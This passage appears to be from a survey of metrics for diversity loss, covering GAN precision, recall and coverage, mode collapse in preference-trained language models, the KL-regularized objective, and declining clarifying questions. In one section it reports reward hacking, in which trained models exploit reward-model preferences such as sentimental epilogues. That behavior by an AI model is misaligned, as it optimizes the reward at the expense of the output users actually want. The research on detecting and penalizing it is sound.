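Sajjadi and colleagues proposed to report quality (precision) separately from coverage (recall). The split is simple when a kind of image is either present or absent. When a model produces every kind but in the wrong proportions, one could blame it for underproducing some kinds (a loss of recall) or for overproducing others (a loss of precision). They therefore calculated a whole curve of precision and recall values. If kind i has share rᵢ in the reference and pᵢ in the model's outputs, each positive number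 λ gives one point:

precision(λ) = Σ min(λrᵢ, pᵢ)

recall(λ) = Σ min(rᵢ, pᵢ/λ)

Two points on this curve are scores from the worked example with behaviors A, B, C, D and T. At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal the stricter score, which gives credit only up to the reference share. As λ approaches zero, recall approaches the yes-or-no version. The new model scored higher on both, although it had lost T.

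Photographs aren't already sorted into kinds, so Sajjadi and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the Inception features of real and generated images into 20 groups, then compared each group's share of the real images with its share of the generated ones. This distinguished the two GANs that generated digits. The GAN with clear digits had higher precision at recall below about .6, and the other GAN had higher precision above that. The method also worked on sentences about five topics, where recall rose as they added topics. But with only 20 groups, a kind of output that makes up 1% of the data will rarely get its own group.

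### Nearest-neighbor recall

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found that the clustering method failed on models with little variety. It gave its lowest precision to a heavily truncated StyleGAN, whose faces were clear but much alike. Their replacement does without clusters. One takes equal numbers of real and generated images, normally 50,000 of each, and converts every image into a list of features with VGG-16, an image classifier. Around each generated image g one then draws a sphere whose radius, ρ(g), is the distance to its kth nearest neighbor among the other generated images. They recommend k = 3. A real image x counts as covered if it lies inside at least one of these spheres:

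recall = share of real images x with ‖x − g‖ ≤ ρ(g) for some generated image g

Precision is the same calculation with real and generated images exchanged.

This recall worked as intended in a test on artificial data. The real data filled five clusters, and a hypothetical generator filled between one and ten, starting with those five. Recall equaled the fraction of the five real clusters that the generator filled. When the generator also filled clusters with no real data, recall stayed at its maximum and only precision fell.

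Precision and recall were also useful for evaluating StyleGAN. FID was about the same for a version whose faces were nearly all broken and one with good but less varied faces, while precision clearly differed. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues removed a network layer intended to increase variety, precision rose and recall fell, so the layer had evidently increased variety.

They also warned that recall measures only how far a model's outputs extend, not how often each kind appears. In one experiment, they replaced a random part of StyleGAN's inputs with the average input, so the generator drew the same face repeatedly. Recall rose slightly, which they attributed to how the method behaves when samples become sparse.

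### Density and coverage

The weak point is the spheres around generated images. An odd image far from all the others has a distant nearest neighbor and therefore a huge sphere, which can take in real images that look nothing like it. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, drew the spheres around the real images instead, where they expected fewer outliers. If ρ(x) is the distance from a real image x to its kth nearest real neighbor, then

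coverage = share of real images x with ‖x − g‖ ≤ ρ(x) for some generated image g

density = (number of pairs x, g with ‖x − g‖ ≤ ρ(x)) / (k × number of generated images)

Coverage replaces recall, and density replaces precision. Density can exceed 1.

A small example with k = 1 shows the difference. Suppose each picture has a single feature, its position on a line. Four real pictures of bedrooms without a wardrobe lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and four with a wardrobe lie at 10, 11, 12 and 13. A generator produces eight pictures, seven of them without a wardrobe, at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. The scores depend on where the eighth picture falls.

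| Eighth picture | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 10.5, a bedroom with a wardrobe | 1.00 | 1.00 | .75 |
| At 3.5, another bedroom without one | 1.00 | .50 | .50 |
| At 20, resembling no real bedroom | .875 | 1.00 | .50 |

The nearest generated neighbor of the picture at 10.5 is at 3, so its sphere has a radius of 7.5 and contains every real bedroom with a wardrobe. Recall is perfect, even though wardrobes appear in one in eight generated pictures instead of one in two. The failed picture at 20 has an even larger sphere, so recall is also perfect in that case, even though no generated picture contains a wardrobe. Coverage is lower in both cases because the spheres around real pictures have a radius of only 1.

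Naeem and colleagues measured how outliers among StyleGAN's generated images affect recall and coverage. They set aside the most isolated images, which tended to be distorted, and gradually added them back until there was one for every ten ordinary images. Recall rose by more than 11% for celebrity faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

Coverage also has a known average for a perfect model, which is 1 − 1/2^k with large samples of equal size, or .969 at the recommended k = 5. Recall has no such formula. When Naeem and colleagues compared two samples from the same 64-dimensional distribution, recall was .67, so a recall well below 1 does not prove that anything is missing.

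### When a mode becomes rare before it disappears

A behavior may decline long before it vanishes. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, starting with 1,000 generated images of each digit. They deleted images of the digits 1 to 9 with a fixed probability and replaced them with images of 0. Standard precision and recall did not change until the probability reached 1 and only 0s remained, although at a probability of .9 each of the other nine digits had already fallen from 10% of the images to about 1%.

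Naeem and colleagues found much the same with digits and with an artificial mixture of ten clusters, where recall held steady until about 90% of the outputs belonged to one mode. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2023) reported in *TopP&R* that recall did not change as six of the seven clusters in a mixture gradually disappeared at the same time.

Recall can miss a sharp drop in one kind of image partly because its yes-or-no rule still counts a kind that has become rare. The spheres also hide the drop. As a kind of image becomes rarer, its remaining examples lie farther apart, so their spheres grow and fill the gaps. Once no more than k examples remain, each sphere reaches a different kind of image, and a single sphere can cover the whole group. This may be why recall for faces with mustaches in *Self-Diagnosing GAN* looked ordinary despite a 26-fold reduction.

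The evidence on coverage is less consistent. Naeem and colleagues saw coverage fall gradually as modes became rarer, while Kim and colleagues saw it fall too slowly. Limbeck and colleagues, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, saw no change until about 70% of the images belonged to one class.

The choice of k probably explains much of this disagreement. Suppose a model produces some kind of image at f times its real rate, with realistic variety within that kind. Around a real image of this kind, each successive neighbor is real with probability 1/(1 + f) and generated otherwise. The real image goes uncovered only if its k nearest neighbors are all real. For large samples and well-separated kinds, this gives

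coverage within the kind = 1 − 1/(1 + f)^k

At f = 1 this is the value that Naeem and colleagues derived for a perfect model. For lower rates it gives the following:

| Rate relative to the real data | Coverage within the kind, k = 5 | Coverage within the kind, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .97 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | .87 | .98 |
| 1/5 | .60 | .84 |
| 1/10 | .38 | .61 |
| 1/100 | .05 | .09 |

Limbeck and colleagues set k to 10. If one of ten equally common classes grows to 70% of the outputs, each of the others falls to a third of its normal rate. The formula then gives coverage over all ten classes of about .95 with k = 10, barely below its starting value, but about .79 with k = 5. With either k, coverage detects a decline that nearest-neighbor recall misses, but a behavior can lose half its frequency with little effect on the score.

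Researchers have tried to repair recall in other ways. Alaa and colleagues calculate R(β), the share of real data covered by the most typical fraction β of the model's outputs. If the two distributions match, R(β) equals β throughout, so they score the deviation:

integrated β-recall = 1 − 2∫|R(β) − β| dβ, for β from 0 to 1

This score declined steadily in their digit test. Kim and colleagues instead estimate how densely the data fill each region and discard regions too sparse to distinguish from noise. Their score came closest to the true decline among those they compared.

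Discarding sparse regions makes a score robust to outliers, but it could also remove a rare behavior from the calculation. Kim and colleagues tested this risk with six common classes of 2,000 images each and four uncommon classes of 500 each. The filter kept the uncommon classes, but each of them made up 3.6% of the data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a very small number of samples cannot form a significant structure, so a behavior that appears ten times in 10,000 outputs might well count as noise.

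Similar problems arise with models that generate graphs, such as molecular structures. Thompson, Knyazev and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, found that the usual graph statistics measured diversity poorly. Several scores borrowed from image research did better when computed on features from an untrained neural network. Limbeck and colleagues repeated the tests on five collections of graphs. As they removed clusters of similar graphs, recall and coverage tracked the loss less closely than the team's own score until most of the clusters were gone. The results also depended heavily on k, the number of nearest neighbors used.

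### The 2025 sanity checks

Most of these comparisons came from papers that proposed a new score, and the new score usually did best. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six existing pairs of scores with the same 15 checks, most taken from earlier papers. Integrated β-recall, which van Breugel and van der Schaar had helped devise, did not do well.

They began by requiring that a score serve a clear purpose, have few adjustable settings, need only a modest amount of data, stay within clear upper and lower bounds, ignore irrelevant changes such as a change of units, and be quick to compute. They then checked each score on artificial distributions for which the right behavior is known, and a program decided whether it passed. Most checks produced two verdicts, one on whether the score moved in the right direction and one on whether it came close to 0 or 1 when it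 should. Each score received 30 verdicts.

Three of the six recall-type scores are newer than those described so far. Recall cover leaves out parts of the data with very little probability. Symmetric recall is the lower of nearest-neighbor recall and coverage. Probabilistic recall replaces the yes-or-no decision with an estimated probability that a real item is covered. The table's last three columns give the verdicts on direction for the checks that removed modes.

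| Score | Passes out of 30 | Modes removed one by one | Nine modes thinned out together | Modes missing, then extra modes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor recall | 9 | pass | fail | pass |
| Coverage | 13 | pass | pass | fail |
| Integrated β-recall | 9 | fail | fail | fail |
| Recall cover | 13 | fail | pass | fail |
| Symmetric recall | 9 | pass | fail | fail |
| Probabilistic recall | 10 | pass | pass | pass |

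Among the scores for realism, precision passed 11 times and density 18 times.

Probabilistic recall was the only score to pass all three checks on removed modes, and Räisä and colleagues recommend it to people who care about missing modes. But the checks were not very demanding. In the one that thinned out nine modes together, a score only had to have fallen by .1 when the decline was 95% complete, so it could pass even if it hardly moved while the modes lost most of their frequency. Coverage's pass is therefore compatible with the late reaction that Limbeck and colleagues observed.

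Every score failed when real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and were identical in up to 1,000 others. Most scores rely on ordinary distances, in which the many identical dimensions outweigh the one that differs. The scores could easily miss a change in a particular behavior for the same reason. For example, whether a reply ends with a question may have little influence on an embedding that mostly reflects the topic.

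Sample size was another common problem. In a check where the real and generated data overlapped by exactly 20%, no score came near 0.2. None had stabilized by 1,000 samples, and some were still changing at around 10,000. Räisä and colleagues concluded that researchers should use these scores only to compare models, and with care, not to judge whether a model is good in absolute terms.

Räisä and colleagues also answered three objections. The first was that artificial data are unrealistic. They replied that simple distributions isolate one fault at a time, and that a score that fails on easy cases is unlikely to work on hard ones. The second was that individual checks might be flawed or irrelevant. They replied that a critic would have to dismiss a great many checks to defend any of the scores. The third was that an imperfect score can still be useful. They agreed, and said that reviewers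 should not reject new scores for failing some checks, but insisted that users need to know which failures matter in their own setting.

The last objection seems only partly convincing to us. Pass counts are a poor basis for choosing a score, because they give a rounding problem in tables of numbers the same weight as a missing mode. Nearest-neighbor recall passed fewer checks overall than coverage, but it passed the check with extra modes, which coverage failed. The comparison also left out the score from *TopP&R*, because a calculation with only 1,000 points had not finished after 30 minutes.

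### What a perfect estimate would still leave out

Oversized spheres, a badly chosen k and small samples all cause estimation errors. Better methods can reduce these errors, and coverage already reduces some of them. But even an exact recall or coverage score is an average over the whole reference, so, like entropy, it cannot show which behavior is missing.

How much the overall score changes also depends on the size of the affected group. Suppose a behavior makes up 1% of the reference and falls to a tenth of its normal rate. Within that behavior, coverage with k = 5 drops from .97 to .38, but coverage over the whole reference drops by only about .006.

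Limbeck and colleagues compared two kinds of problem on CIFAR-10. They moved images into one favored class, either by emptying the other nine classes one at a time or by thinning out all nine together. They argued that a good measure should fall equally fast in both cases, because the same number of images had moved. Their own measure did, but recall and coverage fell faster when the classes were emptied one at a time.

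This requirement is questionable for someone looking for lost behaviors. Suppose half of all the images have moved to the favored class, which now has 60% of them. If the other classes disappeared one at a time, four still have 10% each and five are gone. If all nine shrank together, each still has 4.4%. The score that credits each class up to its reference share is .50 in both cases, as required, so it cannot distinguish five missing classes from none. An exact yes-or-no recall would be .50 in the first case and 1.00 in the second, which is more informative here, although it still would not identify the five missing classes.

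Nearest-neighbor recall gives a yes or no for every real image before averaging them into one score. If the images are labeled, these results can be averaged within each class instead. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did this for eight ImageNet classes generated by BigGAN, using all the training images of each class, typically about 1,300, and an equal number of generated ones. Recall was very low for lemons and broccoli, which means BigGAN had missed much of their variety, even though the FID for both classes was quite good.

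They explain that FID measures distance between features, and real pictures of lemons don't differ much, so a generator can miss most of their variety and still get a good FID. FID alone would therefore have hidden the lack of variety in the generated lemons, even when computed separately for that class. Classes that were difficult for BigGAN, often because they contained human faces or precise structures, had lower precision but higher recall.

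Recall for lemons is itself an average over different kinds of lemon pictures, and it is also subject to estimation error. There are only about 1,300 images, and recall can be as low as .67 even when the two distributions are identical, so a low value should be compared with a baseline. One could split the real lemon photographs in half, calculate the recall of one half against the other, and compare that with BigGAN's recall at the same sample size.

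## Preference-trained language models, 2022 to 2026: diversity scores that move in opposite directions

Narrowing is harder to notice in text than in pictures, because replies can be fluent and differently worded yet all make the same point. Users of OpenAI's models began to describe this in 2022 and borrowed the term "mode collapse" from GAN research. Their main example was text-davinci-002, a model trained to follow instructions. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, an older base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. When users asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, it often replied that there was no single answer.

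At first they blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's choices between pairs of outputs, and the language model is then trained by reinforcement learning to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. But OpenAI's documentation soon showed that text-davinci-002 was trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was the RLHF model, and other researchers found that it didn't share the preference for 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, they found no consistent difference in entropy between the base, fine-tuned and RLHF models. They concluded that RLHF was not a special cause of collapse and, if anything, should be less likely to cause it than ordinary fine-tuning, because RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving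 away from the starting model.

This reply was reasonable, but it relied on the entropy of a single next token. According to one account, OpenAI researchers trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories then ended at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a model may still spread probability across many possible next words before it reaches that ending, so its token entropy could look normal. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) later measured token-level diversity and the diversity of whole outputs separately, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently.

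### Three scores for text

Most of the evidence on whole outputs comes from three scores, each calculated on a set of K outputs. The first, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), counts different sequences of n tokens:

EAD = U / ( V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T) )

Here U is the number of different sequences in the set, T is the total number of sequences and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. The result is an average over n = 1 to 5. When T is much smaller than V, the denominator is close to T, so EAD is roughly the share of sequences that are not repeats. For larger sets the denominator grows more slowly than T, which corrects for long texts repeating words by chance.

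The second score is the average distance between embeddings eᵢ, here from the encoder Sentence-BERT (SBERT):

SBERT diversity = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs

It is near 0 when the outputs are close in meaning, as measured by the encoder. A Vendi score computed from the same similarities usually moves with it.

The third score relies on natural language inference (NLI). A classifier estimates whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. If sᵢⱼ is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both directions, then

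NLI diversity = 1 − average of sᵢⱼ over all pairs

A score of 0 means that the outputs all entail one another, 1 means that they are neutral on average, and anything above 1 means that contradictions outweigh entailments.

The three scores can easily disagree. The table gives the expected results for pairs of replies to the question "When does the museum open?"

| Pair of replies | EAD | SBERT diversity | NLI diversity |
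|---|---|---|---|
| "It opens at nine." / "Visitors can enter from 9 a.m." | high | low | near 0 |
| "It opens at nine." / "It opens at ten." | low | low | above 1 |
| "It opens at nine." / "Which museum do you mean?" | high | moderate | near 1 |

A model that stopped asking which museum the user meant, and gave a wrong opening time instead, would gain NLI diversity.

### RLHF and summaries

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic measurements in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model, to summarize Reddit posts, using about 120,000 examples with human-written summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries and used it in reinforcement learning to produce the RLHF version. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from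 the fine-tuned model and keeps the one the reward model rates highest.

For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1, then calculated two kinds of diversity. Per-input diversity is the score for the 16 summaries of one post, averaged over all posts. Across-input diversity is the score for a set of 500 summaries, one from each post. This second measure could detect a model that writes in much the same way about everything, such as the wedding-party model.

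Per-input EAD and SBERT diversity were much lower after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Across-input diversity fell only slightly on these two scores. Best-of-16 sampling, which chooses summaries with a reward model, did not produce this across-input drop, so reward-model selection can't fully explain it and something about the reinforcement learning must have contributed. NLI diversity, which measures logical diversity, showed no meaningful difference per input or across inputs, so someone who measured only that would have concluded that RLHF did not reduce diversity.

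Kirk and colleagues also ran initial tests on general instructions and found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected the scores were at fault, because the scores were designed for short texts and RLHF models write longer replies. The study compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning but not with the base model, so it could not show how much variety fine-tuning had already removed. RLHF did have clear benefits, as GPT-4, used in place of human judges, preferred the RLHF model's outputs to those of the fine-tuned model, both on Reddit posts and on news articles unlike the training data.

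### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues supplies the missing base model. It compares 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, from summaries and stories to mathematics and code, with 16 outputs per prompt and usually 500 prompts per task. Besides the base model, the versions fall into three lines. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and Instruct models answer directly. Each of these two lines has three versions, taken after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For the Think models, the researchers scored only the final answers, without the reasoning.

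The next table gives the change in SBERT diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its diversity before any preference training, which supports the early objection that RLHF is no special cause. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data. Think's 2.3 million examples came from only two "teacher" models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. But Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, so the 38% in the table is a net figure. The researchers conclude that the composition of the training data determines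 the collapse. This goes further than their experiment, because they did not retrain the same model on data that differed only in the number of teachers. They leave direct tests of the data's effect to future work.

On WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas, the scores move in opposite directions:

| Model | EAD | SBERT diversity | NLI diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | .23 | .540 | 1.16 | 6.9 |
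| Think, after SFT | .73 | .240 | 1.13 | 2.9 |
| Think, after DPO | .83 | .205 | 1.18 | 2.6 |
| Think, final | .80 | .199 | 1.12 | 2.6 |
| Instruct, final | .79 | .202 | 1.02 | 2.6 |
| RL-Zero-Math | .33 | .543 | 1.16 | 7.0 |

The final Think model scores more than three times as high as the base model on EAD, but 63% lower on SBERT diversity and almost the same on NLI diversity. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as varied wording for nearly the same content. Part of the rise in EAD, however, probably comes from less repetition within each story. EAD pools the sequences from all 16 stories, so repetition within a story lowers the score just as repetition across stories does. Base models are prone to repeating sentences in loops, and training that stopped this would raise EAD even if the stories became no more different from each other.

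An AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct stories to the base model's in 97.3% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons, so their stories were no better than the base model's. A developer who cares about the quality of single stories could reasonably choose Think or Instruct, but one who wants sixteen different plot ideas would have to weigh quality against variety.

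The researchers also tested whether the written reasoning narrowed the answers by making the Think models answer without it. They conclude that diversity did not recover, which is right for most tasks but less clear for summarization. On stories, SBERT diversity rose only from .199 to .245. On summaries of Reddit posts, it doubled from .161 to .323, close to the base model's .353, and on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles it rose from .091 to .220. However, the share of Reddit summaries that the judge preferred to a human reference fell from 38.2% to 12.5%, so at least some of the recovered variety may come from poor summaries.

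High NLI scores also don't prove that different opinions survive. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions of value, the final Think model lost 78% of its SBERT diversity, but its NLI diversity stayed above 1, at 1.04, meaning that its answers still contradicted each other on balance. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the answers expressed different stances or were merely inconsistent. They acknowledge that their scores detect narrowing but "cannot determine which perspectives are lost", and that a model could eliminate viewpoints and still score as diverse.

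### How well embedding distance matches human judgment

Much of the case for collapse depends on embedding similarity, so it matters whether this measure matches readers' judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight annotators to rate 90 pairs of responses, first for overall similarity and then separately for meaning and form. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of .417 with the ratings for meaning. Matching the responses sentence by sentence, with the same encoder, raised it to .606. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only .140 with the ratings for form, which was not statistically significant. Annotators judged form by features such as lists, headings and length, which the embeddings largely missed.

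The results for form suggest that replies could be organized quite differently with little effect on the SBERT diversity score. But a moderate correlation on 90 pairs does not make the score useless, and a fall from .54 to .20 is too large to dismiss. This test also used a newer encoder than the one used for Olmo 3.

Qiu and colleagues then compared open models released from 2024 to 2026, one per year from each of five model families, on 25 measures of text. For each measure, they calculated the distance between responses from the same model and the distance between responses from different models. Within models, the distance changed significantly on 22 measures and shrank on 17 of those. This is good evidence that newer models repeat themselves more, since the result doesn't depend on embeddings alone. Between models, the distance changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of those.

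Two measures of how much models differed in meaning moved in opposite directions. Embedding distance fell by 10.0%, which suggests that the models were converging, but sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. Differences in the use of lists shrank by 39.8%, while differences in how responses close grew by 169.0%. The researchers could not hold model size and design constant over the three years, so these trends do not establish a cause.

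They also followed two open training pipelines, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, stage by stage. The embedding distance between the two models fell from .252 after supervised fine-tuning to .172 after DPO and .164 after reinforcement learning, but the models grew less alike in their use of headings and in their openings and closings. Preference training had made the content more similar and some habits of presentation more distinct, so a single "homogeneity" score would have been misleading here whether it rose or fell.

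### Lost variety or lost errors

The share of the missing variety that consists of mistakes varies by task. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on IFEval and 57% to 64% on mathematics. On two programming tests, 38% remained on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval.

These percentages are less exact than they look. The averages published for the final Think model imply larger shares, about 95% for IFEval and 65% for MBPP:

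IFEval: (.333 − .187) / (.349 − .196) = .95

MBPP: (.196 − .064) / (.291 − .089) = .65

Each ratio divides the drop in diversity among correct outputs by the drop among all outputs. The result evidently depends on how one averages over models and prompts. The HumanEval figure is also weak because a prompt counts only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems even once, so its diversity among correct programs is measured on at most 23 problems, probably the easy ones. The objection is partly right for code and mathematics, but on IFEval most of the narrowing affected good outputs, whichever figure one uses.

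Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, asked how much good variety a user actually gets. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify the input but leave open what the program should do with it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs are equivalent if they return the same outputs throughout. The simplest form of their score is

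effective diversity = (number of different valid programs) / K

where K is the number of programs sampled. For stories based on 100 writing prompts, an AI judge rated quality and similarity instead.

Preference-trained models usually scored lower than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning on diversity measures that ignored quality, but higher on effective diversity. At least for code, effective diversity was higher because many more of their outputs were valid, though their valid programs were less varied than those from the other models. Suppose 20 of a base model's 100 programs run and all 20 do different things, while 80 of a preference-trained model's 100 programs run but do only 40 different things. Effective diversity doubles from .20 to .40, although diversity per valid program halves. Some of the base model's 20 behaviors may also be missing from the preference-trained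 model's 40, and the score would not show this.

For code, Shypula and colleagues mostly used a pairwise version of the score, which counts a valid and an invalid program as different. A model would score about .5 if half of its outputs were broken and the other half were copies of one working program, but 0 if it always produced the working program. This makes the results for code harder to interpret. The version for stories avoids this problem by multiplying each pair's difference by the quality of both stories, though it relies entirely on the AI judge.

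The two studies do not really conflict, because they address different questions. A person who wants a few usable programs is probably better off with a preference-trained model. That model may still have lost particular kinds of good output, and neither study lists the kinds that disappeared.

### Similar stories from training meant to keep variety

Developers have tried several ways to prevent the narrowing. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes some methods that favor rare but good responses when building preference pairs, and others that reward a set of responses for differing from one another. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) changes supervised fine-tuning instead. On stories, its annotation-anchored model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap in semantic diversity between an ordinarily fine-tuned model and the base model. A base model can therefore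 be turned into an assistant without narrowing as much as it does under ordinary fine-tuning.

A model may score well on diversity and still write stories that follow the same pattern. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper for a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, examines two features of stories, the emotional arc and the type of opening. According to its abstract, variety in both collapses even in models trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. Researchers had judged these methods by wording and embeddings, which can vary even when every story opens mid-conversation and moves from grief to acceptance.

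The abstract attributes the collapse to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit features that raise its reward without improving the output. If the reward model slightly favors one kind of arc, training can amplify that preference until nearly every story has it. The diagnosis is preliminary, but a second project makes it more plausible. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties during training for habits that emerge as a model learns to raise its reward. Its creative-writing penalties include one for stories that run far too long (from step 25), one for sentimental epilogues that continue for several paragraphs after the story has resolved (from step 50), and one for invented societies that exist only as a metaphor for an emotional lesson (from step 85).

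Each of these descriptions could be used to count the stories that fit it. As the share with a sentimental epilogue rises, the share that ends soon after the climax must fall, and a table of these rates would show both changes directly.

### How a slight preference can take nearly all the probability

The mathematics of preference training explains how a small bias in the reward can have such a large effect. For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives response y, let ref(y) be the starting model's probability, and let R(y) be the reward. Training looks for the π that maximizes

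Σ π(y) R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

The second term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets its weight. Kirk and colleagues used β = 0.05. If one sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero and requires that the probabilities add up to 1, the solution is

π(y) = ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total 1. DPO skips the separate reward model but aims at a solution of the same form. For two responses a and b, the constant cancels:

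π(a)/π(b) = ref(a)/ref(b) · e^((R(a) − R(b))/β)

The odds of one response over another change by a factor of exp(reward difference / β). With β = 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4, and an advantage of 0.5 multiplies them by about 22,000. If the rewards are equal, the odds don't change, so a good behavior that was rare at the start remains rare.

The penalty does little to prevent this because it is a reverse KL divergence, the same direction that penalizes omissions only lightly in GANs. Suppose a behavior has a 5% share and a reward 0.1 lower than that of everything else. Dropping it entirely would raise the average reward by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The penalty would be only about 0.0026, which is the coefficient of 0.05 times a divergence of 0.051, so dropping the behavior would improve the objective. At the exact optimum, its share falls from 5% to 0.7%.

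GX-Chen and colleagues made the general argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026). *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes it this way: common combinations of reward and penalty have an optimum concentrated on one or a few modes, which can happen with either direction of the KL divergence. That casts some doubt on switching from reverse to forward KL, a remedy that Karouzos and colleagues mention.

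The same formula shows what happens to a disagreement among annotators. Reward models usually assume that if a share p of people prefer a to b, the difference in reward is ln(p/(1 − p)). Substituting this gives

π(a)/π(b) = ref(a)/ref(b) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

If the starting model gives a and b equal probability, and these are the only two responses, the trained model's share of a is as follows:

| Annotators who prefer a | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
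|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% |

When annotators split 60–40 between two answers, a model trained with β = 0.05 gives the minority's preferred answer 3 times in 10,000. Researchers call this preference collapse. It can happen even when the annotators and the reward model make no errors, because the training objective amplifies the majority's preference.

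Per-input diversity fell when Kirk and colleagues raised β, although the formula suggests it should rise. The formula describes an ideal solution, and actual training evidently doesn't always approach it. The formula also can't explain the large loss of diversity during Think's supervised fine-tuning, when the model was imitating a narrow set of examples and had no reward to maximize.

Slocum and colleagues (2025) proposed to split the penalty in two. The KL divergence equals a term for how improbable the responses are under the starting model, minus the entropy of the trained model, and ordinary training gives both parts the weight β. If entropy has its own weight α, the solution becomes

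π(y) ∝ ref(y)^(β/α) · e^(R(y)/α)

With α = 1 and equal starting probabilities, a 60–40 split among annotators remains 60–40, and β can stay small. Xiao and colleagues proposed a similar remedy in 2024, an entropy bonus. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reports that the bonus improved the recall of minority preferences, but that Xiao and colleagues did not analyze how much diversity is enough.

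These methods preserve the split in annotators' opinions, which may differ greatly from how often the starting model showed a behavior. With α = 1 and β = 0.05, a response that started at 5% and that 40% of annotators prefer would rise to about 37%. One that only 1% prefer would fall to about 0.9%, even if it is what a few users need.

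## Assistant behaviors counted one at a time: clarifying questions, expressed uncertainty and disagreement

Diversity scores for preference-trained models show that their outputs narrow, but not which useful responses disappear. Some researchers instead choose a behavior that people want, write a rule for recognizing it, and count how often it occurs before and after training. The studies cited here show that a wanted behavior can decline while accuracy or user ratings look good. None of them reports a diversity or entropy score alongside such a count for the same versions of a model, so they do not show a behavior declining while a diversity score rises.

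### Clarifying questions

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three ways speakers check or signal that they understand each other. Speakers ask clarifying questions to clear up something the other person has said, and follow-up questions to learn more about something they already understand. An acknowledgment, such as "I see", counts only if it makes up the whole message. If a question sounds awkward with "OK" in front of it, it is probably a clarifying question rather than a follow-up.

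The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, a language model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next message. GPT-4 then classified both the human's message and the model's. In the emotional-support conversations, human supporters asked clarifying questions in 3.05% of their messages, while GPT-3.5 asked none.

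The study ran the same conversations through several versions of Llama 7B to see what training contributed, including one trained with DPO and another with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The table gives the share of messages of each type.

| | Clarifying questions | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 3.05% | 27.87% | 12.89% |
| Base model | 3.01% | 15.59% | 15.28% |
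| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.24% | 15.21% | 16.73% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 2.11% | 11.21% | 16.11% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 2.58% | 12.12% | 14.05% |

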